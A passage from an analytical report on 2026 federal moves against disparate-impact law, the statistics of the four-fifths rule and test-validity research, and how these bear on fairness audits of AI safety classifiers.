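This is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. Duke Power required a high school education and a general intelligence test, and the office now presumes that both kinds of requirement are job-related. It replies that intentional discrimination was a serious risk in that case, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair point about the facts, but the Court accepted the finding of no discriminatory intent and still ruled against the company.

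The Office of Legal Counsel also attacks the validation rules themselves. It counts 34 items that the Guidelines call "essential" in the written report of a criterion-related validity study, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. A report that omits one without a good explanation counts as incomplete. The office calls the requirements overbearing and says that typical employers can't understand them. It adds that having to pay for a study, and then pay even more to argue in court about whether it was good enough, discourages employers from trying new ways of hiring.

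The Guidelines don't require validation where a test has no adverse impact. But the Justice Department argues in its 2026 opinion that an employer often can't know whether a test has an adverse impact until it has analyzed the results by race and sex, so in practice the rules make nearly every employer do this analysis.

Some of this criticism is reasonable, because the list of documents is long and a small employer would struggle with it. But the office gives no figures for what a study costs, and a researcher would expect to find the items it quotes in a competent study. They include a description of what outcomes were measured and how, averages and standard deviations for the scores, and any statistical corrections.

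### Replies from former officials and civil rights groups

On July 1, 2026, a group of former officials called EEO Leaders, including former EEOC chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarizes their arguments. The former officials say that since 1964 Title VII has banned not only intentional discrimination but also practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities. They object that the Justice Department relies heavily on Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and ignores how the majority reconciled the two halves of the statute. They also say that the department offers no evidence that the established rules push employers into decisions based on race, and that *Callais* is a poor guide because it concerned drawing congressional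 districts by race.

According to Husch Blackwell, the former officials also call disparate-impact law one of the few legal guardrails that make employers examine automated decision systems, and they think the opinion would let employers use AI screening tools without checking them against the job's requirements.

The National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group, disputes the department's description of the law in *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026). The center stresses that employers aren't liable for statistical gaps alone, since they can keep any practice they can justify. It also argues that removing a bad requirement helps everyone it excluded. For example, if an employer stops rejecting people for a late student loan payment when the job has nothing to do with credit, applicants of every race benefit.

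The critics seem to have the better case on the text of the statute. Congress put the burden of proving business necessity on the employer in 1991, and a presumption that nearly all selection procedures are job-related would remove most of that burden. The constitutional question is more open, and the *Ricci* majority declined to decide it. In a 2015 housing case, *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities*, the Court upheld disparate-impact claims under the housing law, with safeguards, but said that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. After *Callais*, it wouldn't be surprising if the current Court narrowed Title VII as well, but it hasn't done so.

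### Legal status on December 5, 2026

The federal retreat began with President Trump's executive order of April 23, 2025, which told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and to repeal their rules on it. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion turned that policy into a legal position. The Center for Workplace Compliance's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* (2026) explains that such opinions bind the executive branch but not the courts. Employers will probably still cite this one when workers sue them.

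The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring rules for the federal civil service, cited the opinion when it dropped the Guidelines. Its interim rule took effect on July 31, 2026, according to the law firm NT Lakis. OPM's announcement says the rule keeps older requirements that federal hiring practices be job-related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis. OPM has therefore kept part of the idea behind validation, even though it calls the Guidelines unlawful and has dropped their detailed standards of evidence.

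On August 7, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, announced that it would no longer bring any disparate-impact claims. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* also lists the four-fifths rule and Fisher's exact test, a standard tool for small samples, among several "suspect" statistical methods. The commission therefore seems to object to counting disparities at all as much as to any particular formula.

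The EEOC's copy matters most for private employers, and the agency is handling its two parts separately. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency planned to rescind the interpretive part, including the validation standards, without first asking for public comment. It planned to issue the final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The record-keeping part needs a proposal and a comment period. By October, the EEOC had sent a rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency has also already withdrawn its affirmative action guidelines, in July, and, as Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance* reports, its guidance on arrest and conviction records, in the autumn.

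As of December 5, 2026, the EEOC doesn't appear to have published a final rule on the Guidelines. Its copy therefore seems to remain formally in force, although the agency has little intention of enforcing it.

If the rescission goes through, Title VII will still prohibit unjustified disparate impact, *Griggs*, *Albemarle* and *Teal* will still bind the lower courts, and private plaintiffs will still be able to sue. The National Law Review notes that employers may also lose an officially approved way to prove that a test was justified. It says whether judges will keep using the validation standards as a source of good practice is an open question. An employer that discards its validation records now might need them later for a defense that the statute still requires.

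State disparate-impact laws also remain in force. California, New York and Texas have such laws, with their own burdens of proof, according to the law firm Constangy's *DOJ says EEOC's disparate impact standards are unconstitutional*. Some states and cities now require audits of automated hiring tools. The 2025 executive order directed the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact laws, so those laws could be challenged too.

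### Which objections would apply to safety classifiers

The constitutional objection is to rules that give people a reason to make decisions by race. A duty to validate every safety classifier against measured harm wouldn't give operators such a reason. Under the Guidelines, an employer can avoid validating a test by evening out its results across groups, and the Justice Department objects to the incentive this creates. A classifier's operator couldn't avoid validation this way, because the duty would apply whether or not results differed by group. The operator would also need no data on anyone's race.

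Comparing miss rates across groups is riskier. If a law fined any operator whose classifier missed harmful messages much more often for one racial group than for another, the quickest way to comply might be to set a different threshold for each race. The department would surely call that a race-based decision. Congress has already banned the equivalent in hiring through the 1991 Act, which forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs by race or sex. A law that only required operators to measure and publish the gap would put less pressure on them, but it might still face a challenge because the department objects even to rules that lead employers to evaluate their practices by race.

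Much would depend on which groups the law compared. The Office of Legal Counsel says that disparate-impact liability for age doesn't raise the same problems, because the courts don't treat age as a suspect classification. A law could probably require an operator to check whether its suicide-risk classifier misses more teenagers than adults. It is less certain that a law could require comparisons by language, because a court might treat language as a stand-in for national origin, even though an operator can see what language a message is in without knowing the user's race.

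Race would also be the hardest of these to measure. An operator that doesn't ask users their race would have to infer it, usually by combining surnames with home addresses. The FTC criticizes this method as unreliable and cites criticism of its high error rates for racial minorities. That objection has some merit regardless of one's view of disparate-impact law, because an audit that puts many people in the wrong group could hide a real gap.

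The case for group audits is stronger for safety classifiers than for promotions, because a classifier can be improved for one group without harming another. New Haven had a limited number of positions, so promoting one firefighter meant another lost a chance. The Justice Department accordingly describes racial balancing as discrimination against whichever group is "balanced down". An operator that collects more examples of a dialect its classifier classifies poorly can catch more harmful messages in that dialect without missing more in others. But human reviewers still have limited time, and lowering the threshold for one group causes more false alarms for that group.

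The cost objection applies to any general duty to validate, even one that doesn't require comparisons between groups. Obtaining trustworthy data on harm probably costs more than documentation. The worry about discouraging experiments may be more serious for classifiers than for hiring tests, because operators need to update classifiers quickly when users find ways around them. These are reasons to limit how much evidence a rule demands and how often, but they don't show that operators should provide none.

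The Justice Department's standard would be a poor replacement. Almost any classifier is a rational way to pursue safety, so nearly all of them would pass a rule that required only a rational purpose, whether or not they prevented any harm.

The Guidelines' history also supports making validation a statutory duty. An administration can withdraw an interpretation fairly easily, and courts no longer defer to agency interpretations as they did in the 1970s. A legislature could impose the duty itself and give an agency clear power to set the technical standards. Congress did only part of this in Title VII, which requires employers to prove that a practice is job-related but doesn't say what counts as proof.

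Existing consumer protection law might cover a small part of this. The FTC says it will no longer treat discrimination as an unfair practice, but the law still lets it act against deceptive claims and practices that cause substantial injury to consumers. Neither power depends on comparing groups. The FTC could arguably still act against a company that, without evidence, advertised a classifier as proven to prevent harm.

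Operators of content classifiers could also make a constitutional argument based on free speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that California probably couldn't force social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A duty to report only error rates and injuries might survive because it would require companies to express less opinion than California's law did.

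## The arithmetic of the four-fifths rule and of false negatives

The four-fifths rule compares selection rates by means of a ratio, which should be at least 0.8:

impact ratio = (people selected from the group ÷ applicants from the group) ÷ (highest selection rate of any group)

In one of the EEOC's examples, an employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants (60%) and 12 of 40 Black applicants (30%). The ratio is 30 ÷ 60, or 0.5. This is well below 0.8, so the agencies would usually find adverse impact.

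An advisory committee on testing first suggested the four-fifths figure because it thought significance tests might be too difficult for many of the people enforcing the rules. The agencies gave a better reason in their questions and answers. In a small sample, even a large real difference will probably not be statistically significant. In an example from Raghavan and Kim that happens to illustrate this, a firm hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, so the women's hiring rate is 0.67 times the men's. If the firm treated men and women alike, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it isn't significant at the usual 5% level.

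### Where the ratio and significance tests disagree

The Guidelines allow exceptions to the 0.8 threshold in both directions. Under section 4D of the EEOC's text, a lower ratio may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference isn't significant, or if a recruitment drive brought in an unusual mix of applicants. A higher ratio may still count if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying.

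The agencies illustrate the exception for small numbers with an employer that hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.75, but if the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black selection rate would have been higher than the white rate. The agencies wouldn't ask for a validity study on these numbers alone, though they would if the pattern continued over time. The exception is sensible because, even if all 100 applicants had the same 20% chance of being hired, the Black selection rate would fall below four-fifths of the white rate about a third of the time.

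*An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* (1979) calculated that the rule often finds a disparity when every group has the same chance of passing, and often misses real disparities. In *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006) simulated two-stage hiring with no underlying difference between groups. With 200 applicants, 12% of them from a minority, selective employers failed the rule between 10% and 35% of the time. Adding a significance test removed many of these false alarms.

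Significance tests can mislead in large samples, because even minor differences become significant with thousands of applicants. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) relies on the ratio for this reason.

The result also depends on which decisions an analyst pools. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) examined about 4 million job applications that one vendor, pymetrics, had screened with online games. It counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Across all jobs, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When analyzed separately, 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, even after correcting for multiple tests.

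### Passing and failing give different ratios

Boston's police department tested its officers' hair for drugs every year. Between 1999 and 2006, 55 of 4,222 tests on Black officers and cadets were positive for cocaine, compared with 30 of 10,835 tests on white ones, according to Judge Kayatta's opinion in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014). Black officers passed 98.7% of their tests and white officers 99.7%, so the Black-to-white ratio of pass rates was 0.99. But Black officers failed 4.7 times as often, so the white-to-Black ratio of failure rates was 0.21.

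The trial judge ruled for the city. The lawyers Califano and Kappelman (2012) reported that the judge refused to consider failure rates because the EEOC's rule refers to "selection" rates and not "exclusion" rates. The appeals court disagreed and held that the officers had shown a disparate impact. The gap was more than seven standard deviations from what chance would produce, and the court ruled that passing the four-fifths rule couldn't cancel out that evidence.

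Kayatta gives a more extreme example, in which a department with 500 Black officers and 1,200 white officers fires 90 Black officers and no white ones. The department keeps 82% of its Black officers and 100% of its white officers, so it passes the four-fifths rule. Comparing firing rates instead would flag this department, but it would also flag one that fired a single Black officer and nobody else.

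The agencies knew about this problem in 1979. Their questions and answers describe an employer that rejects anyone with an arrest record, which disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic white applicants. The selection rates of 90% and 96% give a ratio of 0.94, but Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. The agencies said they would still treat this as adverse impact because the national sample was large and the difference mattered in practice.

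Most safety classifiers would face the same problem if a regulator applied the four-fifths rule to them, because a good classifier catches nearly all harmful messages. One might, for example, miss 2% of the harmful messages from group A and 5% from group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful messages caught | 98% | 95% | 0.97 | Pass |
| Share of harmful messages missed | 2% | 5% | 0.40 | Fail |

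An operator would find it hard to fail a four-fifths rule that compared detection rates. If the classifier detected 98% of harmful messages in group A, it could miss 21% of those in group B, more than ten times group A's miss rate, and still pass. If the rule compared miss rates instead, a classifier could fail over a very small difference. Miss rates of 0.02% and 0.03% give a ratio of 0.67, below the 0.8 threshold, although they differ by only one in every 10,000 harmful messages.

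The four-fifths rule uses the ratio of two groups' selection rates, so whether a given gap fails depends on how common selection is. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first fails the rule with a gap of half a percentage point, and the second passes with a gap of 17 points.

### The ratio outside employment law

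Watkins and colleagues trace how the four-fifths rule became the "disparate impact" metric. Computer scientists dropped the reference to federal agencies, so that a low ratio became the definition of disparate impact instead of evidence for it. They also replaced "selection" with any positive outcome and compared each group with the majority instead of the group with the highest rate, which changes the result whenever the majority doesn't have the highest rate.

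Someone still has to decide which outcome counts as positive, and Watkins and colleagues point out that swapping "yes" and "no" produces a different measure. The choice is usually obvious in hiring, but it varies for safety classifiers, since a flag may direct a suicidal user to a helpline or stop a biologist from getting an answer.

Aequitas, an open-source auditing toolkit, extended the rule further by treating any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair, including ratios of false-positive rates, for which the Guidelines set no such threshold. Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold, but Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who had looked for one there and then taken the 80% figure from another toolkit.

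These criticisms apply more to using the ratio as a pass mark than to using it to decide what to investigate. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) keeps the ratio in something close to its original role. A company whose ratio is below 0.8 has to justify the disadvantage, and the auditor also requires a significance test. Kayatta accepts that the rule has some practical use for agencies choosing cases and for employers that don't want to run a fuller analysis.

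The ratio is also quick to calculate. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, uses it as a screening statistic. The ratio fell below 0.8 in one of 34 comparisons, where an agent selected 50.0% of candidates with names typical of white men and 64.6% of those with names typical of Black women. The paper treats this result cautiously because it rests on only 24 invented profiles, and the ratio doesn't account for sampling error.

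A better defense of the ratio is that biased records of who deserved to be hired can't distort it. Suppose a firm discriminated for years and then uses its old decisions to define a suitable applicant. Raghavan and Kim explain that comparing errors could miss the discrimination, because the "correct" answers already contain it, but that the selection rates would still differ.

This defense is weaker for safety classifiers. The equivalent of a selection rate is the flag rate, which an operator can calculate without labels, but groups with equal flag rates can get very unequal protection. Suppose two groups each send 10,000 messages, and the classifier flags 100 from each, 90 of them correctly. If the first group sent 100 harmful messages and the second sent 180, the classifier missed 10% of the first group's harmful messages and 50% of the second's.

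### What a miss rate requires

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) gives formulas for both kinds of measure. Adapted to a classifier, they are:

- ratio of flag rates = P(flagged | group B) ÷ P(flagged | group A)
- detection gap = P(flagged | harmful, group B) − P(flagged | harmful, group A)

P means probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". Only the detection gap depends on which messages were truly harmful, so the classifier's logs aren't enough to calculate it.

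The Boston case depended partly on this kind of missing information. The officers denied using cocaine and argued that the test produced false positives on hair common among Black people. The department's experts replied that studies had validated hair testing, and that urine and blood tests showed similar racial patterns. The opinion describes no independent record that could have settled which officers had used cocaine. The court could still find a disparate impact, because the officers only had to show that results differed by race. It treated the test's accuracy as a separate question, relevant to the department's defense.

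When the case returned to the appeals court in 2016, the court accepted that the test was job-related, according to NT Lakis. It left a jury to decide whether the department should have used follow-up urine tests to catch false positives.

Employment law therefore allows a disparity to be established before anyone determines who was qualified, whereas an audit of miss rates requires the true labels from the start.

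Raghavan and Kim see an opportunity to obtain those labels before launch. A company developing a hiring algorithm knows how its past employees performed, so it can use that data to compare errors across groups. The developer of a safety classifier also has labeled examples before launch. After launch, both developers face the selective labels problem.

Tests before launch can mislead because the people who apply later may differ from those in the test data, and because the company usually chooses that data itself. Raghavan and Kim warn that a firm could add well-qualified members of a disadvantaged group to make its selection rates look more even. An operator could likewise fill a test set with obvious threats in one language and subtle ones in another, or make every example easy.

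### The fairness study is a closer relative

The Guidelines' fairness study does use outcomes, since it compares test scores with job performance in each group. Psychologists often do this with regression, fitting a line for each group that predicts performance from scores. They then compare the lines' heights and slopes. A difference in either is a kind of bias, and *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*, by Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, investigates both. If one group's line is higher, its members perform better than other people with the same score, so the test underrates them.

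The corresponding property in machine learning is calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same thing in every group. Raghavan and colleagues note that the psychology profession's principles define bias as over- or underpredicting for a group and explicitly reject the idea that fairness requires equal outcomes.

A fairness study and an audit of miss rates both need data on how people actually performed. A fairness study compares how well people with the same score perform. An audit of miss rates reverses this by taking people who would perform well and comparing how many of them the test rejects.

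A test can pass the four-fifths rule and fail a comparison of the groups' false-negative rates, or the reverse. Suppose applicants score either high or low, and the employer hires every high scorer. In both groups, 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers would do the job well.

| Per 100 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers, all hired | 70 | 30 |
| High scorers who do well | 56 | 24 |
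| Low scorers, all rejected | 30 | 70 |
| Low scorers who would have done well | 6 | 14 |
| Share of capable applicants rejected | 6 of 62 (10%) | 14 of 38 (37%) |

A high score means the same in both groups, so this test would pass a fairness study. But it rejects capable applicants from group B almost four times as often as those from group A. Group B has fewer capable people overall, and a larger share of them score low. A gap in miss rates therefore doesn't prove that scores mean different things for different groups, though the capable applicants whom the employer rejects still lose the job.

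Trying to equalize everything doesn't work either. Let p be the prevalence of harmful messages in a group, m the miss rate and f the false-positive rate. Then:

share of flags that are right = p(1 − m) ÷ [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

Suppose a classifier has a miss rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 10% in two groups. If prevalence is 10% in the first group and 1% in the second, 47% of flags in the first group are correct, compared with about 7% in the second. A flag is therefore much weaker evidence against someone in the second group, even though the error rates are equal.

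To raise the second group's share of correct flags to 47% with the same miss rate, the operator would have to cut that group's false-positive rate from 10% to about 0.9%. So when prevalence differs between groups, an imperfect classifier generally can't have equal miss rates, equal false-positive rates and equal shares of correct flags. A regulator would have to decide which of these matters most. Equal miss rates seem a reasonable priority when a miss hurts the user, as with suicide risk. If a flag can lead to a police report, the share of flags that are wrong also matters a great deal.

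### How many harmful cases an audit needs

The number of harmful cases needed in each group to detect a difference between miss rates m₁ and m₂ is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [m₁(1 − m₁) + m₂(1 − m₂)] ÷ (m₁ − m₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For miss rates of 2% and 5%, the formula gives about 585, and a slightly more exact version gives about 590.

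All 590 cases must be truly harmful. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, an auditor who draws messages at random needs about 5.9 million from each group to find that many. Someone would also have to label every message drawn correctly, which at a minute per message would take one person about 47 years of full-time work for each group.

| Miss rates to tell apart | Harmful cases per group | Random messages per group, if 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
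|---|---|---|
| 10% and 25% | 100 | 1 million |
| 2% and 5% | 590 | 5.9 million |
| 2% and 3% | 3,800 | 38 million |
| 2% and 2.5% | 13,800 | 138 million |

The last row has a miss-rate ratio of exactly 0.8. If a regulator applied the four-fifths rule to miss rates this low, few audits could check compliance.

The Boston officers could prove a gap of about one percentage point with roughly 15,000 drug tests because every test counted toward the comparison. An audit of miss rates counts only harmful messages, but auditors must still identify the harmless ones to exclude them.

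Auditors can reduce this work by sampling more heavily where harm is likely, for example among messages that scored just below the threshold. Estimating misses in live traffic is still difficult, though. Testing on a set of known harmful cases takes even less work because it needs only the 590 cases per group, but it measures misses only among kinds of harm that are already known.

Small audits can also make a classifier look fairer than it is. Raghavan and Kim point out that a firm may prefer a small dataset because it is less likely to produce a significant difference. With 100 harmful cases per group, an audit would detect the gap between 2% and 5% about one time in five at best. A rule that accepted "no significant difference" as a pass would give operators an incentive to test less.

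### What to report instead

A ratio could still help a regulator choose which results to examine. For the audit itself, an operator should report for each group:

- how many harmful and harmless cases it tested, where they came from and who labeled them
- the miss rate and the false-positive rate, at the threshold the operator actually uses
- a 95% confidence interval for each rate, showing the range of values reasonably compatible with the data
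- the absolute gap between groups in percentage points, with its own interval

Suppose a classifier misses 12 of 590 harmful messages in group A and 30 of 590 in group B. The miss rates are 2.0% (interval 1.2% to 3.5%) and 5.1% (3.6% to 7.2%). The gap is about 3 percentage points, and the data are compatible with a gap of about 1 to 5 points. Reporting the gap with its range is more useful than reporting a ratio of 0.4, because a reader can see both how large the difference is and how uncertain it is.

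Both error rates are necessary because an operator can reduce misses in one group just by flagging more of its messages. Raghavan and Kim similarly recommend that firms with hiring algorithms report accuracy for each group, check calibration, and document how they defined their labels. They also argue that passing an audit shouldn't protect a firm from later claims of discrimination.

An operator should report results separately for each type of harm and each service. The positions that Bommasani and colleagues analyzed show how easily an overall average can hide a problem. An operator that combined spam with suicide risk might report a small gap even if its suicide-risk classifier worked badly in one language. But dividing the data makes each sample smaller, so the operator would need more cases or have to accept wider intervals.

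No single percentage-point threshold can separate acceptable gaps from unacceptable ones. Kayatta argues this by comparison with medicine, where a small increase in mild side effects may be tolerable but the same increase in deaths may not be. Likewise, a 3-point gap is more serious for threats of violence than for spam.

When an audit finds no significant gap, the operator should say how large a gap the audit could have missed. If a classifier missed 2 of 100 harmful messages in one group and 5 of 100 in another, the difference wouldn't be significant, but the true gap could still be 8 percentage points.

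## Studies linking employment tests to job performance

Psychologists have done thousands of studies comparing test scores with job performance. These studies give some idea of how well a duty to validate safety classifiers against outcomes could work.

These studies usually report a correlation, which a simple model can turn into hiring mistakes. Suppose half of all applicants would do a job well, and an employer hires the half with the highest test scores. If scores and performance follow a standard bell-curve model, the results are:

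| Correlation | Hires who do well | Capable applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure chance) | 50% | 50% |
| 0.22 | 57% | 43% |
| 0.31 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.42 | 64% | 36% |
| 0.51 | 67% | 33% |

The last four correlations are published estimates for cognitive ability tests or for structured interviews, which put the same questions to every applicant. Even at a correlation of 0.51, the employer rejects a third of the capable applicants. A suicide-risk classifier that missed a third of the people at risk would probably not satisfy its operator. A hiring test is "valid" if it beats chance by a useful margin, so a safety rule that used the same word would need its own standard of accuracy.

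### Applicants and current employees

Concurrent studies, which test current employees, are much more common than predictive studies, which test applicants and follow those hired. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the share of concurrent studies in several meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies. The share was 74% for interviews, 78% for cognitive tests in Europe and 98% for work samples, in which people do a piece of the job.

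Most of the evidence that tests "predict" performance therefore comes from current employees, whose performance their employers could already see. Employees may also try less hard on a test than applicants do, and they have less reason to fake their answers.

### The criterion problem

A validation study depends on how well it measures job performance, and for most jobs that measure is a supervisor's rating. Two ratings of the same person often disagree. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports an average reliability of 0.61 for ratings of ordinary employees and 0.46 for ratings of managers, where 1 is perfect consistency. Psychologists hold tests to a much higher standard, and *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) cites a textbook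 minimum of 0.90 for a test used to make decisions about individuals.

Random errors in job performance ratings make a test look less accurate than it is. Researchers correct for this by dividing the correlation between test scores and ratings by the square root of the ratings' reliability. With a reliability of 0.60, an observed correlation of 0.20 becomes 0.26.

Correcting for unreliable performance ratings raises a test's estimated correlation with job performance more when the ratings are less reliable. Assessment centers, where candidates work through simulated tasks, are mostly used to select managers. When Sackett and colleagues switched to the lower reliability figure for ratings of managers, their estimate for assessment centers rose from 0.29 to 0.33. This is legitimate if the rating errors are random, but the correction can't remove bias. Raghavan and colleagues note that job evaluations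 can be biased against minorities, and a test with the same bias as the supervisors will correlate better with their ratings. A regulator that let operators adjust for unreliable harm data in the same way would have to check that the errors were random.

Many studies also don't say what the supervisors were supposed to rate. Some use a single overall score, which might or might not include helping colleagues or breaking rules. The choice of what to measure can affect the correlation more than the choice of test does. In a 1980s research project, the US Army had soldiers do tasks such as fixing a broken radio while a trained observer checked off each step. Army researchers reported that cognitive ability had a corrected correlation of 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency, but only 0.15 with a factor drawn from supervisors' and peers' ratings.

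### Correcting for the people an employer didn't hire

Employers see job performance only for the people they hire. If they hired people with high test scores, those employees' scores will vary less than applicants' scores. This is called range restriction, and it lowers the correlation between test scores and job performance. Similarly, height would seem to matter less in basketball to someone who had only watched professionals.

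The standard correction uses r, the observed correlation, and U, the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among hires:

corrected correlation = r × U ÷ √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

Suppose the observed correlation is 0.20 and the spread among hires is 60% of the spread among applicants. Then U is 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67, and the corrected correlation is 0.333 ÷ 1.035, or about 0.32. The formula assumes that scores relate to performance in the same way among hires and rejected applicants, though nobody observed how the rejected applicants would have performed.

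A spread of 60% results when an employer hires the top half of applicants using only the test. In a concurrent study, the employer normally hired people another way, such as by interview. If interview results correlate at 0.5 with the test, and the employer hired the top 30%, the spread of test scores falls only to about 90%. The correction then raises 0.20 to just 0.22.

Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier meta-analyses corrected for range restriction incorrectly, by taking large corrections from the few predictive studies that reported applicants' scores and applying them to every study, including the concurrent ones. One European meta-analysis had 120 studies of cognitive tests but estimates of range restriction for only 20. Correcting for both range restriction and unreliable ratings raised its average correlation from 0.29 to 0.62.

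Some researchers had no applicant scores, so they estimated U from hiring rates by assuming that employers selected on the test alone. College admissions data suggest that this method can overestimate U. Across 174 US colleges, admission rates implied a U of 1.54 for the SAT, but the actual scores gave 1.2.

The best-known figure in the field, a correlation of 0.51 between cognitive ability and job performance, had a similar weakness. It came from a 1983 analysis of a US government aptitude test. The analysis had no applicant data, so it used pooled employees from many different jobs as a substitute. This implied that the spread of test scores among hires was 67% of the spread among applicants, which would be right only if nearly all the employers had hired very selectively using an almost identical test. In a later set of 264 similar studies, the figure was 94%.

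### The 2022 revision

Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published the standard summary of test validities in 1998, and it has been cited more than 6,500 times. Sackett and colleagues recalculated the figures, usually without correcting for range restriction where they lacked the data to do so. The last column shows how much the estimates vary between settings, excluding the highest and lowest tenth.

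| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Middle 80% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Biographical questionnaire with data-based scoring | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 to 0.50 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.57 |
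| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 |

The validity estimates for cognitive tests and work samples fell by 39%, and the estimate for unstructured interviews fell by half. The estimate for structured interviews fell by only 18%, and the one for biographical questionnaires rose slightly. So the accepted validity of a test can change by a third or more even after decades of research.

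One of the journal's reviewers asked why nobody had published the paper 40 years earlier. Local studies had apparently shown the problem for years. Some practitioners told the team they were relieved, because their own results had never matched the official figures and they had wondered what they were doing wrong.

The revision also affects the legal duty to look for alternatives with less adverse impact. Average Black and white scores differ by about 0.79 standard deviations on cognitive tests and 0.23 on structured interviews. If an employer set the passing score at the white average, the ratio of Black to white pass rates would be about 0.43 for the cognitive test and 0.82 for the interview.

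Revised estimates of how well selection methods predict job performance have weakened an employer's argument that its cognitive test is too useful to give up, even though the test itself has not changed. Under the old estimates, dropping the cognitive test from a combination of six selection methods lowered the overall correlation with job performance from 0.66 to 0.46. Under the new estimates, according to Sackett and colleagues, the correlation falls only from 0.61 to 0.56.

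### The dispute since 2022

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenged the advice not to correct for range restriction in concurrent studies, and identified conditions in which that restriction is substantial. Sackett and colleagues agree that this can happen, but say it does so only when the hiring method correlates above 0.70 with the test and the employer hires at most a tenth of applicants, which they think is true of few studies. In a further reply, *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, they endorse the correction whenever researchers have the information to make it.

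Critics also object that range restriction may have occurred even where data on it are missing. They cite evidence that the spread of cognitive scores among hires is typically around 70% of the spread among applicants. They add that predictive and concurrent studies have historically found similar correlations, which would be surprising if range restriction were much worse in one kind of study than in the other.

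Newer data suggest an even lower correlation between cognitive test scores and job performance. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people. The average was 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after.

Part of the decline may be real. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability*, analyzed 649 correlations from four periods and found a steep fall both before and after correction. They attribute it to rising education. When employers require degrees, applicants for a given job have more similar cognitive scores, which leaves less variation for a test to measure. The decline may also have occurred because fewer jobs are in manufacturing and performance now includes more teamwork, according to Sackett and colleagues.

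The two sides haven't agreed on a figure. *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness* (Oh and Le, 2024) defends corrected correlations as the way to judge a test. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) argues for the continued use of cognitive tests in hiring and admissions.

The old estimate of 0.51 seems too high, since it is hard to reconcile with the later spread of 94%. The new estimate of 0.31 is less certain, and it may be too low for employers that had already screened people on something similar. Much of the disagreement is about how to correct the observed correlations. With an observed correlation of 0.20 and a rating reliability of 0.60, the corrected correlation is 0.41 if the spread of test scores among hires is 60% of the spread among applicants, but 0.28 if it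 is 90%. The Guidelines' rule that employers also report the uncorrected correlation looks wise in hindsight. A rule for classifiers could likewise require the raw counts of misses next to any estimate that covers messages nobody reviewed.

### From one workplace to another

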